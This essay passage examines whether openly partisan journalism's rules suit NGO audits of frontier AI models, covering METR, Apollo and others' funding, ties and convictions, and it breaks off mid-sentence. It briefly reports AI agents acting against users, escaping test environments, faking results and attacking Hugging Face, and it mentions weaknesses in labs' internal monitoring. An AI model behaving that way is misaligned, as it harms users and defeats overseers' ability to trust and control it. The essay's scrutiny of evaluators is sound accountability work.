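# Disclosed advocacy in third-party AI evaluation: do the rules of openly partisan journalism suit NGO audits of frontier models?

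## What are the rules of openly partisan journalism, and what does an AI evaluation consist of?

Advocacy journalism is factual reporting that openly takes a side for a social or political purpose. Readers of *The Nation*, on the American left, or *National Review*, on the right, know roughly where the writers stand before they open an issue. Advocacy journalists have their own rules about disclosing their side and about what they owe to the facts and to their opponents.

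An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can or will do. Developers run many of them on their own products. A third-party evaluation comes from a body that is neither the developer nor its customer, and the most contested ones concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some organisations that publish such tests also have a cause, or have critics who accuse them of having one. An organisation practises disclosed advocacy if it publishes factual work and states the cause it hopes the work will serve. No established literature applies the rules of partisan journalism to AI testing, but they seem a natural guide to practising disclosed advocacy decently. The comparison therefore has to be argued for, and it could fail on any one of the rules.

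### Careless's seven rules

Fandom's wiki entry *Advocacy journalism* reproduces a short list of rules for advocacy journalists that Sue Careless gave the Canadian Association of Journalists in April 2000. The list does not include Careless's reasons, so the purpose stated after each rule here is an inference.

1. Acknowledge your perspective up front. Readers who know the writer's side can allow for it.
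2. Be truthful, accurate and credible: no propaganda, no invention, no quotations out of context, no fudging of vital facts. This is what keeps the work reporting.
3. Do not give opponents equal time, but do not ignore them either. The writer can skip the ritual of balance, and the reader still learns that somebody disagrees.
4. Explore arguments against your own view, report embarrassing facts that help the other side, and put critical questions to your allies. A partisan is likeliest to go easy here.
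5. Avoid slogans, ranting and polemics. Someone who has not yet picked a side can then follow the issue.
6. Be fair and thorough. This catches whatever the other rules miss, and it is the hardest to check.
7. Use neutral sources to establish facts. A hostile reader can then accept a fact without trusting the writer.

Only the first of the seven rules concerns disclosure, so announcing a position is not enough to satisfy them all. Apart from the permission to deny opponents equal time, the other six would also suit a reporter with no cause.

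The Fandom entry also gives a made-up example in which a publisher opposes a new power plant in "Anytown, USA" and runs a five-part series on the harm it will probably do. The series plays down the expected benefits, and its reporters avoid interviewing credible supporters. Every sentence could be true, and the publisher could print "we oppose this plant" above each instalment, but the series would still break Careless's rules on opponents and on embarrassing facts. In Al Jazeera Journalism Review's *Beware of Activist Journalists*, a former foreign news editor similarly says that war reporters have to report the full truth even when it makes the "good" side look bad.

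*The Interim*, the Toronto monthly that printed Careless's talk in May 2000, was itself a clear example of openly partisan journalism. Anti-abortion campaigners founded it in 1983, after Toronto news outlets ignored a visit by Bernard Nathanson, a founder of the National Abortion Rights Action League who had turned against abortion. Mastromatteo (2008), in *Pro-life publication newspaper ponders its future*, reported that the paper relied heavily on money from Campaign Life, an anti-abortion group, and that its name was a message to supporters to keep going until federal law fully protected the unborn. Its perspective was obvious, and its reputation as overly political or single-issue lost it support even among some Catholic pastors.

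None of this makes the seven rules a code. They are one practitioner's advice to a meeting of colleagues, and they bind nobody. (Little else about the speaker is certain. The Living Church's *Sue Careless*, an author page, has a Toronto religious journalist of that name, senior editor of *The Anglican Planet*, who is probably the same person.)

### Labelling the writer, or checking the method

The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American membership body, deals with advocacy much more briefly. Its 2014 code of ethics says, "Label advocacy and commentary," which SPJ explained is meant to alert the reader. Other provisions apply whether or not work is labelled, including a ban on deliberately distorting facts and an instruction to give access to source material where relevant and appropriate. SPJ's members approved a revised code in October 2026, with 93% in favour. It remains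 a voluntary framework with no enforceable rules, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026).

SPJ's members label other people's advocacy, but they have a side too. Their 2014 code told reporters to "give voice to the voiceless", which is a cause of sorts. CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) recounts that the drafting committee struck the phrase in August 2026, after one journalist objected to emotionally charged language and to the assumption that anybody is voiceless. The draft replacement, which asked journalists to "counter the unfair marginalization of those with less power", is calmer but still takes a side.

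In The Open Notebook's *How to Be (or Not to Be) an Advocacy Journalist* (2016), a science writer who had spent a decade at environmental organisations describes a regional SPJ meeting where worries about advocacy came up in every workshop. The keynote speaker stressed two instructions from the code: avoid conflicts of interest, and label advocacy. A conflict of interest is a financial, personal or career stake that could sway someone's judgement, such as the Bush administration's payments to the broadcaster Armstrong Williams to support its No Child Left Behind education plan. Advocacy usually grows out of conviction, a political, ideological or moral belief that could sway someone's judgement with no personal gain, such as an editor's opposition to abortion. An AI evaluator can easily have both a conflict of interest and a conviction, and disclosing one does not tell readers about the other.

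Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel, whose book *The Elements of Journalism* is widely taught in journalism classes, hold that objectivity belongs to the method of verification, not to the journalist, who will have opinions like anybody else. Rosenstiel titled a 2020 keynote "Objectivity Is Not Neutrality", and the International Symposium on Online Journalism later published the session (ISOJ, 2021). The idea's advocates in the 1920s realised that people could not be objective and wanted a procedure modelled on science to compensate. The Women's Media Center traces a later version to Philip Meyer, who argued in 1973 that scientific method could help a journalist "reduce the size of the leap from fact to interpretation".

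According to Nieman Reports' *Why Objectivity Still Matters*, investigative reporters look for something tangible to measure conduct against, such as a law, a written policy or a set of statistics. They gather views from different kinds of people and spend much of their time trying to disprove their own findings. On this view, readers learn rather little from a label, since a campaigner can do objective work and having no opinions doesn't stop a reporter from doing terrible work. Careless's list combines a label, the acknowledgement of a perspective, with rules of method on vital facts, embarrassing facts and neutral sources.

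### How somebody makes an evaluation

A view of objectivity borrowed from science should carry over easily to AI testing, which at least looks like science. Whether it does depends on how people produce a test result. A small example, with invented numbers, is a test that measures how often a chatbot gives voters wrong information.

An evaluation starts with choosing what to test. "Wrong voting information" could mean a wrong registration deadline, a wrong polling place, a false claim about fraud, or all of these. The evaluator also has to pick the chatbots, places and languages, and has already decided that voting deserves a test more than, say, tax advice does. The evaluator's convictions often influence these choices, which partisan journalists would consider normal. *The Interim* exists because its founders thought other editors had passed over a story. Similarly, a group that campaigns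 for access to voting may test chatbots' answers about voting because it expects to find errors, and it may well be right.

The evaluator then runs the test. Suppose it has written 100 questions and obtained the correct answers from election offices. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the evaluator asks each one three times, each in a fresh conversation, and collects 300 answers. It also has to make decisions about elicitation, which means the prompts, tools and effort a tester uses to bring out what a model can or will do. It could ask a plain question ("When is the deadline to register?") or one with a false assumption built in ("What number do I text my vote to?"). The second kind will probably produce more errors, but some real voters do ask confused questions. The evaluator also has to choose between the ordinary app and the interface for software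 developers, and decide whether the chatbot may search the web. Somebody then marks the answers and has to decide how to score one that gives the right deadline but an old phone number.

Suppose the markers find 36 wrong answers. Interpreting the result means turning that count into a statement about the chatbot. As a share of all 300 answers, it is 12%. But if 14 questions went wrong once, eight went wrong twice and two went wrong all three times, the chatbot failed at least once on 24% of the questions. If a question counts as failed only when most of its three answers are wrong, the figure is 10%. An evaluator can honestly report any of these figures from the same transcripts, provided they explain which one it is. Decisions of this sort, about prompts, repeats, marking and thresholds, are analytic choices, meaning ones that an evaluator could reasonably have made differently. Readers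 can't interpret "36 wrong answers" without the denominator, which is the full number of trials, prompts and models behind the count.

The 12% is also subject to ordinary statistical uncertainty. Even if the 100 questions were a random sample of what voters ask (they almost never are), the rate across all such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 17%. The figure also doesn't show whether 12% is bad, which depends on what voters would use otherwise and on whether the errors are outdated phone numbers or wrong deadlines that would keep someone from voting.

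The last stage is recommending action. The company might send every voting question to an official website, a legislature might require testing before elections, or voters might do best to avoid chatbots. The 12% is compatible with any of these, and with doing nothing, because a recommendation also needs a view about the burdens involved and who should bear them. Some journalists who focus on a particular problem don't recommend action. Bill Keller, a former editor of the *New York Times*, went on to edit The Marshall Project, a nonprofit newsroom that draws attention to problems in American criminal justice. Keller says in Nieman Reports' *Where Does Journalism End and Activism Begin?* that its job is to supply credible information that anyone can cite for their own aims: "we don't prescribe, we don't endorse". Careless's rules contain no such restriction. An evaluator could follow either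 approach and publish the same 12%.

### Tests, rankings and audits

An evaluator can publish its work in several forms, which require different amounts of trust. The voting example is a test, which gives one or more models a single task and measures the result.

A graded ranking of companies combines test results, often with information that no test measured, such as whether a company has published a policy. Suppose Company A scores 6 out of 10 for the accuracy of its voting answers and 9 for its election policy, while Company B scores 8 and 5. With equal weights, A wins by 7.5 to 6.5. If accuracy counts for 80% of the grade, B wins by 7.4 to 6.6. The grade therefore includes the ranker's opinion about what matters, whereas a test report could put that opinion in a separate paragraph of recommendations.

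An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard and ends in a judgement that others rely on. Suppose the chatbot company claims that at least 95% of its voting answers are correct, and that staff check them against official sources before each election. An auditor would examine the records, perhaps rerun the company's test, and then declare whether both claims hold. A city government might rely on that declaration to put the chatbot on its website without repeating the work. The auditor has less freedom than the tester, since the claims and the standard largely fix the question. But other people rely much more on the auditor's judgement, which is why so much of auditing standards concerns independence. A campaigning group that writes its own questions and reports an error rate has run a test rather than an audit, even if its findings are critical.

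### Facts that nobody can look up

The publisher in Anytown argues from facts that exist whether or not anyone writes about them, such as the builder's record or a local politician's business ties. A suspicious reader can look these up, along with the expected benefits that the series played down. The chatbot's 12% figure, by contrast, didn't exist until the evaluator wrote the 100 questions, settled on three repeats and decided what to count as wrong. Careless's advice to use neutral sources works for the answer key, because election offices can confirm a deadline, but no office keeps a record of the chatbot's true error rate. A reader could ask the chatbot the same questions, but would get new answers, possibly from a model that the company has since altered.

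With some exceptions, a partisan article argues from facts that a reader can look up, while an evaluator creates a fact and then reports it. Newspapers also produce new facts when they commission polls, and an evaluator who publishes every question and answer gives readers plenty to look up, which is consistent with SPJ's line about access to source material. Do the rules that Careless offered to people who argue from existing facts still work for evaluators?

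## Which evaluators of frontier models have a cause, and what do they tell readers about it?

Most organisations that publish tests or grades of frontier models want something from governments or AI companies. Some campaign openly, while others describe themselves as researchers and also give policy advice. METR, the best known of the second group, faced attacks throughout the autumn of 2026 from people who doubted its independence. Readers can usually find out what an organisation wants and who pays it, but they often have to look in several places.

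### Groups that campaign openly

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit with offices in London and Washington, campaigns against online hate and disinformation. It has lobbied for laws to make technology companies answer for harm on their platforms, and it tests chatbots much as it used to test social networks, by posing as a user and counting what goes wrong. CCDH says that charitable trusts and members of the public fund its work. Readers are unlikely to mistake its reports for neutral ones, because they usually open with a call for action from the chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and end with demands on companies and lawmakers. This practice comes very close to Careless's first rule.

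Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit best known for its age ratings of films and games for parents, now also rates AI products for the risk they pose to children. It backed a 2025 California bill to restrict children's use of companion chatbots, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and it has used its test results to argue for such laws. Its money comes from donors, foundations and businesses that license its ratings. It has also been a partner of OpenAI since 2024, and in January 2026 the two merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children and AI. Its cause would tend to make it strict with chatbots, while the partnership might make it gentler with OpenAI's, so parents need to know about both.

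The Future of Life Institute (FLI) runs the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts gives each developer a letter grade based on evidence FLI has collected. FLI also organised the 2023 open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Its president, Max Tegmark, was due to brief US senators on the dangers of AI on 16 September 2026, alongside Ajeya Cotra of METR, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

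In the 2025 editions of the Index, FLI described itself as an independent nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks. That is true, but almost anybody could support that aim. An organisation can disclose its mission without its demands, which are usually more informative. A reader who also knew that FLI wants a ban on superintelligence would learn much more, because several of the companies in the Index are trying to build it.

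SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores how well AI companies manage risk and helps to draft European technical standards. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, quotes SaferAI's executive director, Henry Papadatos, who called companies' voluntary disclosures good but said they depended on the companies' goodwill, "and I don't think that's sufficient". Low SaferAI scores would support his position, but the scores may also be accurate, and he may hold the position because he has seen them.

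### Researchers who also advise governments

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is harder to classify. It is an American nonprofit that studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its website says that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and that the world therefore needs early warnings backed by evidence. Many informed people think this fear is misplaced, so it counts as a conviction here. But METR does not present itself as an advocate. It says it publishes research so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. Its president, Chris Painter, likewise told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems doing (Painter, 2026,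 *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

METR does have views on policy, though. It has answered US government consultations on AI accountability, risk management, reporting requirements and the national AI Action Plan, and published an essay arguing that testing models just before release is an inadequate way to manage risk. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in a 2026 incident that also involved OpenAI, METR urged companies to track such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). By then, METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results.

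A critic could reasonably call this advocacy, especially as METR does the kind of investigation it recommends. METR could answer that telling officials what a measurement implies is an ordinary part of a researcher's job. METR also has an intellectual stake that gets less attention. It prototyped a way for developers to strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers have adopted policies based on this idea. When METR reviews a company's safety work, it may therefore be reviewing something it helped design.

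Donations pay for most of METR's work, and a contract to advise the European AI Office brings in a little more. METR names many of its donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute, but it does not say how much each gave. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it does accept a lot of free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models.

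METR's rule on donations from AI lab employees has become stricter. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once told potential donors in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Barnes gave this as one example of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs.

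Apollo Research looks for scheming, which it defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It takes the opposite view of company money. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo says it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, because a mature evaluation industry would work that way. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not take part in evaluating it. Philanthropy has also paid for some of Apollo's work. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a grant of $2,178,700, which followed an earlier one in 2023.

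In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing quickly and that a separate team would build safety products, beginning with software to monitor AI agents. Apollo now tests models for scheming, sells a tool for catching agents that misbehave, and advises governments on the danger. All of this is easy to find on its website. But a finding that scheming is common would help Apollo sell its tool. The conflict-of-interest rules it published two months before the change cover payments from the companies it evaluates and the finances of individual staff, but don't mention products.

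Other researchers haven't settled on a norm about company money either. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, says on its *Support us* page that it receives funding from large AI companies such as Google, along with government agencies and an electricity research institute.

### The dispute over METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on frontier AI companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the access of an employee. He gave METR as an example, compared the arrangement to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to it at once. METR, previously a research group that companies consulted, now looked like a possible inspector for the industry, and people began to ask whose interests it served.

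Curi reported on 18 September that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the top AI companies. By the end of the month, Huo (2026) had also noted questions about the science and the field's independence in a public radio report, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Despite these doubts, Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

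METR's critics object to the funders it depends on, its connections and its beliefs. They tend to raise these objections together, often in one paragraph, but the evidence for each is different.

### Money

METR answers the charge about money by saying that it takes no funding from frontier labs. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are worth cash, and that METR could make millions of dollars by reselling the ones it gets for free. Gyges is sure that METR never would, and resale seems irrelevant.

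A more serious worry is how METR would manage if a company stopped supplying tokens. Barnes had already listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. Anthropic itself says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, and METR has more trouble meeting the operational condition.

Gyges also traces an indirect link between METR and investors in Anthropic. These investors are the primary funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is the main source of grants for nonprofit work on AI. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut that tie, but says it recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone understood that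 the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. A more ordinary explanation is that METR and RAND were already working together. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) had announced the funding for their parallel work two years earlier.

Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader version of the argument in the post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticising the AI Evaluator Forum. The Forum, a group of twelve organisations including METR, had published an open letter asking companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which then set up evaluators. Bak-Coleman suggests that readers would not trust a body called "Cleaner Futures" if investors in BP and Shell paid for it through a charity.

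The comparison is uncomfortable, and placing a nonprofit between the donor and the evaluator doesn't remove the problem. But the comparison fits some donors better than others. An oil investor who funds pollution research probably hopes for reassuring results, whereas many AI safety donors give because they are worried, and a reassuring result might persuade them to spend their money elsewhere. Neither Bak-Coleman nor Gyges identifies an evaluation that came out wrong because of its funding.

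### Personal ties

The critics have a stronger case on personal ties, because METR agrees with much of what they say. Gyges quotes a METR report which disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". The report added that METR worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some lab staff. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks the statement about social ties understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges argues that METR would probably fail a similar test. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public.

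Curi gives more specific examples. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That addresses the most serious complaint, that an investigator examined a company while married to one of its directors, but leaves open when Christiano and OpenAI first discussed the seat.

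Bak-Coleman finds similar connections across the forum. Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are plausible and explain why the ties exist, but they won't reassure a reader who worries that evaluators go easy on their friends.

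METR staff are supposed to write down every potential conflict and ask whether publishing the details would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks the connections as a whole fail METR's own test, even if each person involved has sold their shares and means well. People involved in the forum responded by citing AEF-1, its minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) remains unsatisfied.

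Some of Gyges's other objections would apply even to an evaluator with no personal ties to the developer. METR told reporters that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can withdraw METR's access at any time. These are good reasons to doubt that METR could do a bank supervisor's job. METR may have agreed, at least in its earlier years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a statement in which METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Gyges complains that METR did not say something similar when Amodei made the comparison to bank supervisors.

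### Conviction

The accusation that METR belongs to effective altruism is mainly about conviction. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the best ways. The movement also involves donors and friendships, which is partly why people confuse the three charges.

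The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) is the most hostile version. The foundation campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, and it regards AI safety as that industry's next project. It argues that safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, that philanthropists subsidise journalists to cover them, and that the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. It also objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders. The foundation acknowledges its perspective up front, but "blob" is the sort of slogan that Careless told advocacy journalists to avoid. Readers can learn very little from somebody's opinion about immigration about how they will count a coding agent's failures. METR's belief that people could lose control of AI is far more relevant, and METR publishes it on its website.

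In September 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group in Washington, raised a more careful concern that evaluators share a school of thought. CDT is harder to dismiss as an enemy of the field, since it belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum and Bak-Coleman names it as an exception to the forum's dependence on money from effective altruists.

The Senate hearing of 30 September illustrates the concern. Painter testified for METR, as did Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, for his own organization. Hobbhahn (2026) warned in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that AI capabilities were outpacing efforts to make the systems behave as intended. Daniel Kokotajlo also testified. He sits on Apollo's board and left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) guessed there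 was about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. The witnesses may all be right, but senators who heard similar worries from METR and Apollo had less independent confirmation than the number of witnesses suggested.

Suppose five evaluators each have a 10% chance of making a certain mistake. If their mistakes are independent, all five will make it together once in 100,000 cases. If the mistake comes from an assumption they all share, they will make it together once in ten. Hiring more evaluators from the same circle would hardly reduce that risk, even if none of them had a financial interest or a friend at the company.

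### Leniency and alarm

The critics also disagree about which way METR is likely to err. Gyges expects it to go easy on Anthropic, while the Foundation for Freedom Online expects it to exaggerate danger. The same evaluator could have both biases if, for example, they were too pessimistic about AI in general but too trusting of the company where their friends work. The biases could cancel out, but that isn't guaranteed.

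Each kind of influence can push in more than one direction. A fee from the company under test usually encourages leniency, because the evaluator wants to be hired again. Donations from worried people and sales of monitoring software encourage alarm. Friendship with staff at one lab could lead to a favorable report on that lab and a harsh one on its rival. Fear of losing control of AI will mostly encourage alarm, but it could also make an evaluator protective of a company that seems to share the fear.

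For some results, it is hard to say which finding would be lenient towards the developer. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment for the work and that other reasonable analytic choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. A high figure alarms people who fear rapid progress, but it is also good advertising for Anthropic. Tests of safeguards are easier to interpret. METR reported new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and in OpenAI's in October. This is some evidence against simple favouritism, though it can't show what a team with no ties to the companies would have found.

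METR is fairly good at disclosing company influence inside its reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The sentence about social ties also appeared in a report, where readers of the findings would see it. That sentence covers friendships and office space but not METR's beliefs, which it explains on its About page. Apollo likewise describes its mission on its website, and its published conflict rules concern money. An evaluator could easily add a line to each report such as "most of us think there is a serious risk of losing control of AI". Some readers would trust the findings less, and others would trust them more because they share the worry.

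## Does knowing the evaluator's perspective help readers judge the result?

Careless told advocacy journalists to acknowledge their perspective up front, presumably so that readers could allow for it. An AI evaluator might do this with one extra sentence near the top of a report. To use that sentence, readers have to work out which way the evaluator's beliefs would push the result and then correct by roughly the right amount. That is a lot to ask, and researchers have tested whether people can do something similar.

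### The case for openness

In *Transparency is the new objectivity* (2009), a post on Joho the Blog, David Weinberger of Harvard's Berkman Center writes that readers used to believe a report because they thought its author was objective. Now they can believe it because they can see the sources and values that led the author to its conclusions. At the 2004 Democratic convention, Weinberger asked the Pulitzer-winning reporter Walter Mears whom he supported for president. Mears replied, more or less, that nobody could trust his articles if he told them. Weinberger answered that nobody could trust his own blog unless he disclosed whom he supported.

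Press critic Jay Rosen uses "the view from nowhere" to describe journalists' pose of having no position. According to Joho the Blog's notes on a later debate, Rosen thinks this pose is getting harder to trust and wants journalists to disclose their perspectives to readers. The other side argued that journalists show their commitment to balance by keeping their opinions private. In *On transparency, objectivity, and the near occasion of subjectivity* (2009), a Nieman Lab writer reasonably asked why reporters couldn't aim for both transparency and objectivity.

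The slogan is of limited help to evaluators because Weinberger made an exception for science. In a longer version for KMWorld (2009), he wrote that "objectivity still is required for much of science" because a good experiment makes the scientist's preferences irrelevant. An AI evaluation is at least partly an experiment, so on this view the evaluator should remove the bias rather than disclose it.

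Kevin Elliott, a philosopher at Michigan State University, doubts that scientists can remove their perspective from their work. In *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment* (2019), he points out that scientists constantly make decisions that evidence doesn't settle. Toxicologists, for example, divide the dose that seems safe for animals by a safety factor to get a limit for people. If 100 units a day is safe for rats, a factor of 10 gives a human limit of 10 units, and a factor of 1,000 gives a limit of 0.1. Both limits start from the same rat data, and the difference comes mostly from how the toxicologist weighs public health against the cost of regulation.

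Scientists also have to decide how much evidence is enough. In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Congress that global warming was already happening. Some colleagues were reluctant to go that far, and one worried that a few cooler years could derail climate policy. Elliott thinks scientists should be as clear as they can about their data, methods and assumptions, so that others can see where values influenced the work.

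Elliott also admits that such openness is often only a warning, because it doesn't always show how the result would have differed. Readers who learn that the toxicologist cares about public health can guess that the limit is on the low side, but not whether it is low by a factor of two or a hundred. If they also know the safety factor, they can redo the calculation in a few seconds. Readers who object to the kind of data scientists collected, rather than the analysis, usually have to run a new study. In the invented voting test, anyone with the transcripts could recalculate the 12% error rate as 24%, but a reader who disliked the questions would have to run a new test.

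### When openness lowers trust in sound work

Stephen John, another philosopher, thinks that scientists have no basic duty to be open. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, he uses climate science to argue that the demand for openness can be dangerous. He argues that people who accept a scientific claim assume that claims which meet scientific standards deserve belief, and that scientific institutions work well enough for published claims to meet those standards. But most people have a mistaken picture of how good science works. Summarising John's argument in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, Figdor (2023) explains that people may think a good scientist is never dogmatic, when a new theory often needs stubborn supporters until the evidence comes in. If they see how scientists really behave, they may stop believing sound claims.

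The usual example is the release of climate scientists' emails just before a 2009 summit. One email mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". The emails looked terrible, but Alfred Moore writes in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (2018) that on closer inspection they showed nothing like corruption or fraud.

John's worry applies easily to AI testing. A reader who believes that proper testers have no opinions might see the line "most of us think there is a serious risk of losing control of AI" and reject a count that the testers had made correctly. The effect would also depend on the reader. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust while openness about bad news lowers it, and only readers who share an evaluator's fear of AI would see its disclosure as good news.

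John's remedy is much less attractive. He suggests that experts may sometimes gloss over complications to lead lay people to true beliefs, which he calls "well-leading" them. Alfred Moore objects that this can't work once the audience finds out, and that it helps only experts whom people already trust. By the autumn of 2026, METR's critics were going through its disclosures, its funding and its staff's friendships, so if an evaluator leaves a belief out of its report, someone else will probably publicize it.

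Moore also points out that people rarely judge experts on their own. They rely on what he calls trust proxies, such as elected representatives, newspapers or campaign groups that have looked into the matter for them. During the AIDS crisis, for instance, the activist group ACT UP learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them. A line about an evaluator's beliefs could therefore help a reporter or a rival evaluator decide where to look, even if most readers can't use it.

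### Coins in a jar

Nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency*. The best-known evidence against disclosure comes from an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers. The estimators earned money for accuracy, but some advisers earned more if the estimate was high, and only some estimators learned about this.

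The estimators who knew about the conflict generally didn't discount the advice enough, and the advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew. Cain and colleagues suggest that an adviser who has given fair warning may feel morally free to exaggerate more, and that an adviser who expects a discount may inflate the figure to make up for it.

Disclosure can leave people worse off, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the jar holds $20. An adviser with an undisclosed conflict says $24, and the estimator believes it and is wrong by $4. When the conflict is disclosed, the adviser says $30 instead. The estimator sensibly subtracts $4, guesses $26, and is wrong by $6.

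Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later studied the two mechanisms separately in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Sunita Sah directly replicated this work in 2019 and, like them, found little or no sign that disclosure made estimators less accurate or led them to discount the advice more. If people who know about a conflict do about as well as people who don't, the disclosure hasn't helped them.

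Other laboratory experiments have produced results more favorable to disclosure, and in some of them feedback, sanctions or social norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020) aren't persuaded, and argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas doctors' bias is often unintentional. The same must be true of most AI evaluators. A researcher who fears that humans will lose control of AI isn't trying to fool anybody, so readers can't just ignore the result. They have to estimate how much that fear influenced it, which the researcher may not have noticed.

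In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, Don Moore, one of the coin-jar experimenters, gives the example of a doctor with an outside financial relationship. A reader may well conclude that the relationship influenced the doctor, he says, "but to what extent?" Readers of the voting test face the same problem. An honest tester could report an error rate of 10%, 12% or 24% from the same transcripts, depending on the counting method. Suppose the tester publishes 12% and discloses that it campaigns for access to voting. A reader who takes off a third to allow for bias gets 8%, which is lower than any of the three rates. The reader could not know from the disclosure that the tester had already passed up the 24% figure.

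Disclosure could also change the behavior of the people who must disclose. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews American laws that make public the payments doctors receive from drug companies. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. But the federal law of 2012 had little impact on average payments and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. An evaluator can also turn down a donation that would look bad in a report, but it is harder to give up a belief, so any benefit of this kind should be smaller when evaluators disclose convictions.

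### Doctors and drug companies

Readers might instead correct too bluntly for an evaluator's perspective. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, gave 269 American internists summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. They varied each trial's rigour through features such as its size, its dropout rate and whether it was randomised. They also varied whether the summary named a large drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency) or no funder.

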